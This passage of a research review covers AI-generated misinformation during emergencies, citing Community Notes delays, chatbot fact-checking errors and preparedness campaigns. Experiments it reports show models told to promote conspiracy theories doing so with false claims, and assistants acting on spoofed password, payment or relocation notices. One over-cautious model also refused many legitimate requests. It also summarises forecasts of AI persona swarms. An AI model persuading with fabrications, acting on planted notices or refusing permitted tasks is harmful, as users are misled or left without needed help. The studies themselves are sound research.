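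Both results may overstate how well AI fakes spread. A fake enters the data only if somebody notices it and writes a note, and AI-generated posts attract fewer notes than others. The data may therefore be missing many fakes that hardly anyone saw.

High engagement also does not mean that people believed the posts. In the earlier study, about 30% of the AI-generated posts were about entertainment, compared with 17% of the others, and only 2% were about health, compared with 9%. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI material drew likes more than the replies and reposts that suggest active discussion. Someone who likes a strange or funny picture may know that it is fake.

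In Drolsbach and Pröllochs's study, a language model rated 45% of AI-generated misleading posts as highly believable, compared with 42% of other misleading posts, and 32% as hardly believable, compared with 30%. These figures do not clearly support the study's conclusion that the AI-generated posts were slightly less believable, because slightly larger shares of them were rated at both extremes. The ratings are also weak evidence of what people believed, since no human readers took part.

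### How quickly corrections appear

Notes usually take hours. The table gives median times from the post to the first proposed note, which readers in general cannot yet see.

| Misleading post | Time to first note |
|---|---|
| AI-generated image | 11.7 hours |
| AI-generated video | 11.3 hours |
| Genuine image with a false description | 9.4 hours |
| Genuine video with a false description | 9.1 hours |
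| Health post of any kind | 10.4 hours |

The figure for health posts comes from *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), which covers about 30,000 notes. Notes that reached a verdict took another 7.2 hours, and 88% of the notes never got enough votes to reach one. *Better with Experience* (2026) also reports delays of several hours for health posts, whether they contained text, images or video.

Once someone had flagged a video, raters were more likely to agree about it if it was AI-generated. About 36% of posts with AI-generated videos received a verdict on at least one note, compared with 30% of posts whose videos had false descriptions. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that visible flaws in AI material make it easier for raters to agree. That advantage may shrink as the tools improve. When the researchers tested automatic detectors on images from X, accuracy fell as newer image generators came into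 use.

The delay before a note appears greatly reduces its effect. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin et al., 2025) tracked 40,078 posts in 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note. It compared each of these with a weighted average of posts that had spread in the same way but had no visible note. Posts gained 46% fewer reposts than expected after a note appeared, but only 11.6% fewer over their whole life.

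The difference between these figures shows how late the notes were. Notes reduced later reposts by 46% but all reposts by only 11.6%, so about three-quarters of the expected reposts had already happened by the time a note appeared (1 − 0.116 ÷ 0.461 = 0.75). The same calculation for views, which fell by 13.5% after the note and 5.5% overall, suggests that about 59% had already happened.

*Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that more than 99% of misleading posts on X had a reply disputing the claim before anyone wrote a Community Note. But readers have to open the replies to see the objection, then decide whether to trust a stranger.

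A first note after 11 hours could help during an outbreak, but it would come too late for the first minutes after a chemical release. These are medians for posts of all kinds, and a fake about a major attack might attract notes faster because many people would be watching. The fake Barrett video suggests that professional fact-checkers can still take a day or more.

### Chatbots during breaking events

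Users on X now commonly reply to a claim by asking the chatbot Grok whether it is true, according to Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025*. Grok's answer could come much faster than a Community Note, but it helps only if it is right.

In August, Full Fact (2026) reported 39 major errors by chatbots over five months of testing. The subjects included wars and AI-generated images, and one chatbot described an AI image as real. Some answers improved within days, but several chatbots gave false information even after Full Fact had published articles on the claims, so putting an accurate correction online is not always enough to correct chatbots' answers. The count does not measure how often an ordinary user would get a wrong answer, and the test questions were probably harder than most because they concerned false claims already in circulation.

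Chatbot errors can also get into corrections. Chrysidis and colleagues found that some Community Notes writers linked to answers from Grok or ChatGPT as evidence. AI systems can now write notes too, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. This could make the first note appear sooner, but people would still have to rate it, and a quick note may be wrong.

### Doubt about genuine footage

Arsen Ostrovsky survived the Bondi shooting with a head wound. Within hours, a friend posted a photograph of him covered in blood. By late the next evening, a Russian disinformation site had published an AI-generated image of someone painting his face red, according to RNZ's *Racist and antisemitic false information spreads online following Bondi Beach terrorism attack*. AAP's *AI image pushes Bondi Beach attack conspiracy* describes how social media users presented an image of this kind as proof that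 he was a "crisis actor" and that the government had staged the attack.

Here the fake was used to discredit a real photograph, but the effort did not depend on AI alone. *YouTube defends video that falsely claims Sydney massacre survivor is 'crisis actor'* (McGuirk, 2026) describes a video in which four men talked about Ostrovsky's supposed make-up. A Google executive told a government inquiry in July 2026 that the video met YouTube's standards and would stay online.

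Victims of a chemical attack could also be accused of staging it. Rescuers in Douma faced that accusation before people could easily generate pictures of the supposed staging.

Attempts to expose fakes can also discredit genuine material. Grok, for example, wrongly labelled a London police video as fake. In another case, a proposed Community Note wrongly accused the American broadcaster MSNBC of showing misleading footage of a protest. The system waits for users to agree on a note, but people shared a screenshot of this one before others had finished rating it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

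The extent of such doubt is less clear. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact, reported by Gulf Today, only 3% of people said they found it very easy to tell a genuine online video from an AI-generated one, and nearly half said political misinformation had affected their trust in institutions. These answers show a lack of confidence, but they do not show whether people would dismiss a real evacuation order.

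### Whether a larger supply matters

Simon, Altay and Mercier made the best-known sceptical argument in 2023, when they wrote that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They argued that most people pay little attention to the misinformation already available, and those who seek it out can find plenty, so producing more would change little unless more people wanted it. They also argued that greater realism would not matter much, since a false caption on a real photograph already works well.

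Evidence from the 2024 elections fitted this view. Full Fact's editor saw "relatively few signs" of deepfakes gaining traction during the British campaign, according to Press Gazette's *Politicians claims rather than AI fakes*. Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* reports that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found no conclusive evidence that AI content had changed the result of any major election that year, although they saw a growing risk to public trust.

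The supply of AI-generated falsehoods has grown since then. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that by October 2026, AI-generated material made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checked. That figure reflects only what one charity chose to check, and it does not refute the sceptics, who never denied that supply would rise. The data from X are a better test. They suggest that AI fakes get more attention than other misleading posts, which weakens the claim that the extra supply goes unread. But the total effect could stay the same if AI fakes only take attention that older kinds of falsehood would otherwise have received.

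The sceptical argument is weaker for emergencies than for elections. It depends on most people having little interest in false claims and plenty of reliable news. After an attack, people urgently want to know what happened and whether they are safe, and officials may have nothing to tell them for hours. A single false message during that time could do harm even if the total amount of misinformation hardly changed.

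The sceptics have a stronger case on realism. The Kerala messages made people flee even though they involved no AI. A fake video of an official might persuade people who would ignore such a message, but the cases from 2025 and 2026 do not show how many, because nobody compared how people respond to each.

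## Experiments on AI as persuader and as corrector

A chatbot can answer a reader's objections as they arise, whereas most of the AI fakes recorded in 2025 and 2026 made the same claim to everyone who saw them. In experiments with nearly 4,000 Americans, chatbots raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as they lowered it. A correction straight afterwards reversed the increase. In other experiments, a short warning beforehand roughly halved the effect of chatbots on political attitudes. None of these experiments tested a false safety instruction, and all the participants had time for a conversation.

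### Promoting and refuting conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 people. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then had a written conversation with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed about 91% of the theories as false.

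The first experiment, with 1,092 participants, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by an average of 13.6 points when the chatbot promoted it and fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot refuted it. The difference in size could be due to chance. Refutation changed belief by at least 40 points in 16% of people, compared with 7% for promotion. The experiment had no control group that talked about an unrelated subject, so these figures compare belief before and after the conversation, but earlier studies with the same method found almost no change in such groups.

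The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, and its safeguards made little difference. In the third, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when promoting | Change in belief when refuting | Share of promoting claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without its usual safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
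| Standard, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The instruction to be truthful cut the harmful effect by about two thirds and left the benefit of refutation almost unchanged. The harm fell partly because the model did not argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations meant to promote it. In those conversations, it often began by giving accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. The instruction also weakened the model's case when it did argue for the theory.

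Some of the harm remained because true statements can mislead. A chatbot can pick suggestive facts and leave out the context, much as social media users did when they shared a genuine monkeypox planning exercise as proof of a plot. The most accurate quarter of conversations with the standard model still raised belief by 11.5 points, even though a fact-checker who examined their claims one at a time would have found little to correct.

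Someone who wants to mislead people can leave out the instruction to be truthful, so the safeguards that companies build into their models matter more. The fourth experiment compared four of the most advanced models available at the time, all of which had permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief | Conversations in which it tried to | Share of claims that were false |
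|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused in another 15.6%. A capable model can therefore resist such instructions, but this offers limited protection because anyone can switch to a model that follows them. Claude made about half as many false claims as Grok or Gemini but raised belief at least as much. This again suggests that persuasion does not depend on outright falsehood.

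Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Refuting the theory reduced the share of participants who would post in support of it by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the share rose by less than 9 points, and both increases could be due to chance. Nobody published anything, so the results only measure intentions, but they suggest that people are more careful about what they post than about what they privately believe. That caution might slow the spread of a rumour, but it would not help someone who privately believed a false all-clear and went outside.

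### How well corrections worked

After a conversation in which a chatbot promoted a belief, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and another chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Belief also fell with the standard GPT-4o, ending 3.2 points below its starting level.

These corrections reached every misled person at once, and the correcting chatbot had a record of what that person had heard. Health authorities could not match this after a real attack, because they would not know who had talked to a misleading chatbot or which claims it had made. Costello and colleagues also measured belief immediately after the correction, and the effect may not last. The effect of Covid-19 fact-checks had disappeared by the next survey, a month or two later.

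The evidence is mixed on whether people like a misleading chatbot better than an honest one. In the first two experiments, participants rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, and the paper's abstract presents this as a general finding. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments and left out conversations where the model hadn't followed its instructions, the refuting chatbot got slightly better ratings. Trust in AI predicted susceptibility more clearly. People with more trust in AI changed their minds more in both directions, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political views made no reliable difference.

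### Refuting rumours days after an attack

A chatbot can draw on years of published rebuttals to well-known conspiracy theories, but after a new attack, even investigators may know very little. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could still reduce belief in conspiracy theories in that situation.

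One experiment ran 3 to 11 days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, and another ran 6 to 8 days after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The main analyses covered people who already suspected a conspiracy, 472 in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk experiment. Half of the participants talked with a version of Google's Gemini that tried to change their minds. A quarter read a sheet of 15 checked and sourced facts about the attack, and the rest debated with the chatbot whether cats or dogs make better companions.

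| Effect of the chatbot on belief in the participant's own theory (0 to 100) | Trump | Kirk |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the chat about pets | 7.0 points lower | 7.5 points lower |
| Compared with the fact sheet | 5.6 points lower | 6.5 points lower |

The difference between the rows implies that the fact sheet lowered belief by only about one point. This matters for crisis risk communication because officials usually publish something much like a list of confirmed facts. Unlike a list, the chatbot could respond to each person's stated reason for suspicion. Its advantage over the fact sheet was less consistent on other questions. For example, it did not clearly reduce belief in a cover-up of the Trump shooting more than the fact sheet did.

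The chatbot argued differently when it had fewer facts. Almost nothing was known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, and in those conversations the chatbot relied less on facts and logic than it did with older conspiracy theories, and more on the case for waiting until more was known. It also asked more questions, such as what evidence would support the person's suspicion, and more often advised checking reliable sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and there the chatbot argued much as it did about older theories, but with more emphasis on the harm that conspiracy theories cause. The researchers did not assign these approaches at random, so they cannot tell which of them worked.

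Emphasising what is still unknown does not always increase trust in official explanations. The chatbot did not increase trust in the explanation of the Trump shooting, perhaps because officials had no clear one to offer. It did increase trust in the explanation of Kirk's killing, but not significantly more than the fact sheet did.

In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the chatbot wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. Wrongly denying a toxic release in the same way could be dangerous. The chatbot was instructed to argue against a conspiracy whatever the truth, so it could also talk people out of a suspicion that later proved correct.

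The follow-up results were mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, police found another gunman near Trump, and the researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers about the incident. Those who had talked with the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of saying the truth would stay hidden from most people. The researchers had not preregistered this study.

The researchers did preregister the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, in which 872 returning participants answered questions about an attack on a church in Michigan. The earlier conversation had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about that attack. It seemed to reduce more general conspiracy beliefs, such as the idea that people engineer disease outbreaks on purpose, by 3.3 points out of 100, but this result was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for who had come back. People whose beliefs had changed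 more in the original session tended to hold fewer conspiracy beliefs a month later, but this correlation might have another cause.

A chatbot of this kind could be useful during an outbreak, but people who distrust the authorities would first have to agree to talk to it, as paid participants in a study do.

### Tailoring and the number of claims

One explanation for why chatbots are persuasive is that they tailor arguments to the individual. Another is that they can produce many relevant claims in a few minutes.

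*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting and suggests that this may be because studies used it in different ways. It cites research in which a personalised version of GPT-4 persuaded people more successfully than humans did on a wide range of political topics. This result does not show how much personalisation contributed, because the model might have beaten humans without it.

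*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on the number of claims. The study used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in 91,000 persuasive conversations. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 percentage points of persuasion. The way the researchers trained and instructed the models increased persuasion most, and the methods that worked best also tended to produce more claims. Tailoring was not among the strongest factors.

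The average correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, with a margin of error from 0.05 to 0.99. The correlation does not show that making more claims makes a model more persuasive, because models that make more claims may also argue better in other ways.

The number of claims cannot fully explain why chatbots persuade people, because the fact sheets about the Trump and Kirk shootings contained 15 facts and had little effect. Facts probably persuade more when they address a doubt the person has just expressed. A chatbot can tailor its facts this way from the conversation alone. Rules against using personal data would therefore not remove most of a chatbot's power to mislead, and an official chatbot could be persuasive without collecting such data.

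### The forecast of coordinated AI personas

Unlike a single chatbot, which has to persuade people by argument, a large group of fake accounts might also persuade them by seeming to agree with one another. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of "swarms", groups of AI-controlled personas that keep stable identities, coordinate with each other and adapt to how people respond, with little human supervision.

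They argue that people take the views of their peers as evidence. A claim seems more likely to be true when many apparently independent strangers report it, even if one operator controls them all. Older networks of fake accounts were often detectable because they posted near-identical messages. AI personas could vary what they write, which would make the agreement look genuine and the network harder to detect.

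According to Schroeder and colleagues, these harms depend on how platforms rank posts and deal with fake accounts, and people may respond by relying more on verified news sources. In a similar operation by Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016, just 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content posted, and researchers detected no change in opinions or voter turnout. But Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could remove some of the limits that came from relying on human staff.

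The forecast had not come true by October 2026. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reports no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, and predicts that people working with AI tools will be the more immediate problem. After one state-backed campaign adopted AI, it produced more articles, and readers in a survey experiment found them no less credible.

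In a chemical emergency, the danger would be that many AI personas posing as neighbours all report that the gas has cleared or that everyone is leaving. None of the experiments described here measured how people respond to a group of AI personas in a real or imagined emergency.

### Warning people about AI

A warning that AI may try to persuade people contains only the forewarning part of a prebunk. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy or another political issue with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. Beforehand, some participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

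The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the chatbot would take did not make the warning detectably better. The absolute effect was small, at about two points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots did not change attitudes very much even without the warning.

Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, which is reassuring, but the warning could still make people resist accurate advice. Orchinik and Rand did not test chatbots meant to help, and they acknowledge that warnings may affect factual beliefs differently. Participants also read the warning just before the conversation and knew they were talking to AI. Someone who received a false message from an account posing as a neighbour would have no such cue.

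People cannot reliably recognise AI text on their own. In Loth, Kappes and Pahl's *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), 154 participants rated whether news items were written by a human or an AI, and their average ratings were similar for both kinds. The study is small and used older models, but text from newer models is unlikely to be easier to spot.

A longer lesson about how AI works may also help. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduced a game in which players act as a language model in training, and compared it with a video on the history of AI among 274 participants. Afterwards, a chatbot asked people to donate to charity, asked them for money without giving a cause, or recommended a hotel. Players had 42% lower odds than video viewers of doing what the chatbot asked or recommended, but the true reduction could be anywhere from 1% to 66%. Giving to charity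 and choosing a recommended hotel are not mistakes, so the game may have taught people to resist AI in general rather than bad advice.

### A prebunk against AI-generated falsehoods

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test of technique-based prebunking against AI-made claims. The researchers analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages and identified 13 groups of persuasion strategies. Appeals to fear, conspiracy theories and fabricated information tended to appear together. The team turned these patterns into a written briefing with practice questions and added a reminder that a persuasive style does not make a claim false.

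They then randomly assigned 749 American adults to this briefing, one of three alternatives, or no briefing. Everyone rated the believability of 20 claims on a seven-point scale; 13 of the claims were false and written by AI. They measured discernment as the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims.

| Claims | Change in the gap with the full briefing, compared with no briefing |
|---|---|
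| All | +0.23 points, not significant |
| On unfamiliar topics | +0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) |
| On familiar topics | +0.04, not significant |

The main result was therefore negative, and the encouraging result applies only to unfamiliar topics. Those topics matter here because few people know much about nerve agents or rare pathogens. But participants rated their familiarity with each topic after the briefing, which might have affected their ratings. More people also dropped out of the groups that studied the strategies, so those who finished may have been more motivated.

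Belief in true claims was almost identical in every group, so the briefing did not make people generally more suspicious. The reminder about persuasive style may still be worth including, because genuine emergency warnings are also frightening. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the list of strategies without the reminder, its ratings of true claims fell but its ratings of false ones did not. They did not detect this effect in people.

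Guo and colleagues also gave the briefing to GPT-4o-mini and had it rate the claims while simulating American adults. The gap widened by 1.29 points, more than five times as much as among real people. An agency that tested its prebunks only on simulated people could badly overestimate how well they work.

Such material can also be misused. The researchers found that knowledge of the strategies made AI-written falsehoods slightly more believable to simulated readers, though the briefing more than offset this. They release the detailed data only on request.

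### Prebunks written by AI

Fact-based prebunks take time to write, which is a serious weakness if AI can produce new false claims within minutes. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could write the prebunks. Before the 2024 American election, 4,293 registered voters read either an AI-written prebunk about one of five election rumours or an unrelated article about office work. They then read an article that promoted the rumour.

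Belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 out of 10 in the control group and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among people who had read the prebunk. The prebunk mostly stopped the article from persuading people and did little to reduce existing belief. The difference of about half a point was smaller a week later but still significant. Prebunks that researchers had reviewed did no better than those used straight from the model.

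The process still needed human work. The researchers repeatedly revised the instructions to the model until its articles needed no editing, and they gave it a US government agency's answers to common questions about election security. In the first hours after an unidentified chemical release, nobody would have an equivalent set of reliable facts, so the method is better suited to predictable rumours or a long outbreak.

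A larger trial by the same team, reported in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), compared articles with conversations. About nine-tenths of the 5,432 registered voters talked with a chatbot, and the rest read an article. In each format, some people received a prebunk and others received material on a different election topic. Prebunking lowered belief in the rumour by 0.32 points out of 10 immediately and by 0.20 points when the researchers surveyed people again after the election.

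Articles and chatbots had similar effects on belief in the rumours, although the article groups had only 624 people, too few to detect a small difference. This seems to conflict with the Trump and Kirk experiments, where a chatbot clearly outperformed a fact sheet. One likely reason is that the election articles refuted the rumour directly, while the fact sheets listed what was known about the attack and left readers to draw their own conclusions. If so, officials could improve a list of facts by stating the rumour and explaining why it is wrong, which costs much less than running a chatbot.

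The prebunks also lowered belief in rumours on an election topic they had not covered. The drop was 0.48 points, larger than for the rumours they did cover. Linegar and colleagues take this as a sign of broader resistance. However, all these rumours concerned election fraud, so the result does not show that a prebunk about one chemical rumour would help with a different kind of claim.

### When AI systems are misled

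People increasingly use AI assistants to read messages and carry out tasks, so a false notice can cause harm through an assistant as well as through a person. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues tested this on five language models in October 2026 (*Beyond Belief*, 2026). They wrote 196 false notices, each paired with a legitimate one. Some asked for passwords or payments, and others announced changes to schedules, locations or procedures. Each model first rated how credible a notice was, then received a user's request to act on it, along with simulated tools for tasks such as sending messages, making payments and updating calendars.

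The models acted on 27% to 99% of the notices they had just rated as untrustworthy, depending on the model. When they were not asked to rate the notices first, harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points.

The models had more trouble rejecting false notices about changes of place or procedure than obvious scams. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused every harmful request for passwords or payments but acted on 48% of these notices, even though it rated their credibility very low. A false notice that an emergency shelter had moved would look much like them. The models had no way to check such details, which suggests that an assistant should be able to consult an official source before passing on a message.

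A simple forewarning reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, by 8 to 21 percentage points. Prebunks that added examples and refutations did no better. With the forewarning, Gemini's harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of legitimate requests it carried out also fell, from 89% to 48%. An assistant this cautious could fail to pass on a real evacuation notice.

Additional training on false and genuine notices worked better than prebunks for the two models that received it. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had to rate each message first, it acted on 27% of real-world false claims and scam texts, compared with 78% before the training. It still carried out nearly all legitimate requests. Without the rating step, it acted on 71% of the harmful messages, and the results varied widely between training runs.

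## Exercises, plans and national campaigns

Governments have sent preparedness advice to millions of homes, and surveys in Sweden suggest that most people read it and pick up some practical facts. But surveys of the Swedish and Israeli campaigns did not test whether people became less likely to believe false claims. Similarly, exercises can show how quickly officials approve a message, but not whether a frightened public would believe it.

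### Sweden's household brochure

In November 2024, the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency (MSB, since renamed) began mailing 5.2 million copies of a brochure on crisis and war, enough for every household, according to MSB's *Snart landar broschyren Om krisen eller kriget kommer* (2024). This edition was the fifth since 1943.

MSB's brochure *In case of crisis or war* (2024) covers false information and chemical and biological weapons on separate pages. It warns that foreign powers and others may spread half-true stories, stir up strong emotions, or fake images, videos and voice recordings. It advises readers to check several sources, share only what they know to be reliable, and look for official confirmation when something serious has happened.

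For toxic fumes, the brochure advises people to go indoors, close the windows and doors, switch off the ventilation if possible and listen to the radio channel P4. For chemical or biological weapons, it tells them to take cover as they would in an air raid, preferably in a civil defence shelter. For air raids, it also suggests cellars and underground stations. These protect against blast, but some toxic gases are heavier than air and collect in low places, so the general advice could mislead someone who has no civil defence shelter nearby.

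One line in the Swedish brochure is a short fact-based prebunk. It says that Sweden will never surrender if attacked and that "Any suggestion to the contrary is false." A government can dismiss reports of surrender in advance because it can decide never to surrender, but it can't dismiss evacuation orders in the same way because leaving is sometimes the right thing to do. The closest alternative is to tell people where a genuine order would appear, as the brochure does by naming the radio channel P4.

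MSB's *Undersökning visar* (2025) surveyed 2,009 people after the mailing and compared some of the answers with a survey from the previous September.

| Survey answer | Before the mailing | After the mailing |
|---|---|---|
| Know where to find information on preparing | 58% | 68% |
| Know what Sweden's preparedness looks like | 30% | 38% |
| Agree that total defence duty applies from age 16 to 70 | 42% | 49% |
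| Plan to improve their own preparedness | 57% | 63% |

About 64% of respondents had read or otherwise taken in the brochure's contents, roughly twice the share of British participants in Hildebrand and Bleetman's study who remembered the emergency booklets. If the brochure caused the whole 10-point rise in the first row, and only among those 64%, their knowledge rose by about 16 points. But every household received the brochure, so there was no control group, and news about the war in Ukraine may have caused part of the change.

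In the survey, 39% also said they had felt worried when the brochure arrived, compared with 24% for the 2018 edition. MSB attributes the increase to the worse security situation. Brommesson and Bengtsson (2019), in *Staten som kommunikatör*, provide better evidence on lasting fear, because they asked a panel the same questions just before the 2018 mailing and two weeks after it. They found no general rise in fear, although respondents became more afraid of severe power cuts and of attempts to destabilise democracy. Respondents also assigned citizens more responsibility for preparedness, but their trust in the authorities did not change significantly.

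People do not engage equally with preparedness brochures, even when every household receives one. Research from Örebro University found that engagement with Swedish preparedness campaigns varied with social background, political involvement and confidence in the authorities. The people who most need persuading to believe official advice may therefore be among the least attentive to it.

### Teaching Swedes to spot disinformation

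Sweden also has a Psychological Defence Agency, which opened in 2022 and gives the public advice under the slogan "Don't be fooled". Its *Handbook for private individuals* advises readers to watch out for upsetting or frightening material. As with the videos on emotional language, a genuine warning about a toxic cloud would also fit that description. The research centre NATO StratCom COE has evaluated how the agency trains people in its courses, but the evaluation did not cover what the public believes.

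An experiment with films gives a better idea of what such advice might achieve. Wagnsson, Östervall and Angwald (2025), in *Naming the enemy*, randomly assigned 1,054 people, representative of the Swedish population, to watch one of two films on media literacy or an unrelated film. One taught people how to check sources, and the other warned specifically about disinformation from Russia. Both media literacy films made people better at identifying unreliable information without reducing their trust in reliable sources, and the film about Russia gave the best results on both measures.

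This is encouraging, because the main objection to prebunking is that it makes people doubt everything. But Sweden has unusually high trust in its institutions, and the researchers have called for longer follow-ups to see whether the effect lasts. Naming an enemy is also risky when the source of an attack is unknown, because people primed to expect Russian lies might be quick to believe a false claim that Russia was responsible. In the Swedish Defence University's *We can get better at detecting disinformation without losing trust* (2025), Wagnsson warns against encouraging an "us versus them" attitude.

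A second study from the same university found that accuracy fell with each older age group. MSB's survey provides the least information about older people, because it included too few people over 65 to report their answers separately.

The effects of school lessons on disinformation may not last long. Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) describes a study of 459 upper secondary students in which short lessons had no long-term effect on their ability to tell credible news from misleading news. This is consistent with the forgetting researchers have measured in adults. The study suggests that a single lesson is not enough, but it does not show that a longer course would work.

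### Israel's campaign against foreign influence

In March 2025, Israel's National Cyber Directorate launched an advertising campaign to "inoculate" the public against foreign influence online. It spent about 3.5 million shekels on television, radio and online adverts aimed at the general public. Ipsos' *אפקטיביות קמפיין* (2025), an evaluation for the government's advertising bureau, surveyed 511 people before the campaign and 511 about three weeks later. The samples excluded ultra-Orthodox Jews.

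When shown the adverts, 65% of people said they had seen or heard them, which was below average for government campaigns of similar cost. Viewers liked the humour, and 95% of those who remembered the campaign found it convincing that every citizen could help stop hostile content. But only 63% of people who recognised images from the advert could say what its message was, and about half of those mentioned phishing, a form of online fraud.

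| Agree to a large or very large extent | Everyone, before | Everyone, after | Remembered the campaign | Did not remember it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People should check the source before sharing | 95% | 92% | 95% | 88% |
| People should report suspicious content to the authorities | 78% | 72% | 76% | 65% |

Ipsos points out that people who remembered the campaign gave better answers than those who did not. But they did no better than the whole sample had done before the campaign. The most likely explanation is that people who already cared about the subject were more likely to notice the adverts. The clearest sign of success is that the share who agreed most strongly about checking sources rose from 61% to 67%, although total agreement fell slightly. The campaign's results suggest that popularity is weak evidence of effectiveness, and the survey did not ask anyone to judge a false claim.

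### Taiwan, Finland and the European Union

Taiwan published a new civil defence handbook in September 2025 and later began sending it to households. Like the Swedish brochure, it tells readers in advance that any claim of surrender during an invasion is false. Taiwan also relies on fast rebuttals. Under a rule promoted by its former digital minister, Audrey Tang, ministries should answer a rumour within 20 minutes, in no more than 200 words and two images. A 20-minute response would be far quicker than the Community Notes and fact checks after recent attacks, but still too late for the most critical 15 minutes after exposure to a toxic chemical.

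Finland published its national preparedness guide online in November 2024 instead of mailing it to every home. This makes the guide easy to update, but people have to look for it and may lose access in a power cut. Finnish schools also teach media literacy over many years, which is more promising than the short lessons tested in Sweden.

The European Union's preparedness strategy of March 2025 contains 30 actions for EU institutions and member states. The best known is to encourage households to keep at least 72 hours of supplies. These would help people stay indoors during an outbreak or after a chemical release, whether or not they had seen a false claim. The strategy is a plan for governments, so any effect on the public will depend on what each country does with it.

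### The warnings of early 2022

Before and during Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the American and British governments tried something closer to a real-time prebunk. On 3 February 2022, American officials said that Russia was planning a fake video of a Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners. Two weeks later, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council that Russia might invent a pretext for war, possibly by staging a fake chemical attack or even carrying out a real one.

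In March, the White House answered Russia's story about American weapons laboratories in Ukraine by warning that Russia might be preparing to use chemical or biological weapons itself, or to stage an attack and blame someone else. The British prime minister, Boris Johnson, gave a similar warning the next day. These statements debunked the laboratory story, which was already spreading, and prebunked a possible staged attack.

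The warnings predicted a specific falsehood and explained why somebody would spread it, as a fact-based prebunk should, but they offered less refutation. When a reporter asked for evidence of the planned video, a State Department spokesman said officials had made the intelligence public by announcing it. People who already trusted the American government could accept this answer, but anyone who remembered its false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had reason to hesitate.

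Russia did not use a staged chemical attack as the pretext for the invasion. The warnings may have deterred Russia, Russia may have changed its plans for another reason, or the intelligence may have been wrong. The warnings' effect on public belief is also unclear because there was no control group. The laboratory story continued to circulate in the United States despite official denials.

Advance warnings about staged chemical attacks can also lead people to dismiss the victims of a real one, as Russian and Syrian officials encouraged them to do after the Douma attack. Blinken avoided part of this problem by saying that an attack could be either staged or real.

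### What an exercise can test

The United Nations handbook by Marelli and Diaz Garcia is mainly about debunking. It explains how officials can analyse a false claim, decide whether to respond, and refute it. Deciding whether to respond matters because a public denial can spread a rumour to people who had never heard it. The handbook appeared in December 2022, just as chatbots were becoming popular, and much of it concerns extremists, terrorists and criminal groups on social media. It contains practical advice but no tests of whether that advice works.

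An exercise can at least test whether officials can follow their own procedures. If a warning needs approval from five people in turn and each takes six minutes, it will go out after half an hour, twice as long as the most critical period after a chemical exposure. A timed exercise would reveal the delay, and the agency could then approve a standard message in advance. Exercises can also show whether the police, hospitals and health agencies give the same advice, and whether anyone is responsible for watching for rumours.

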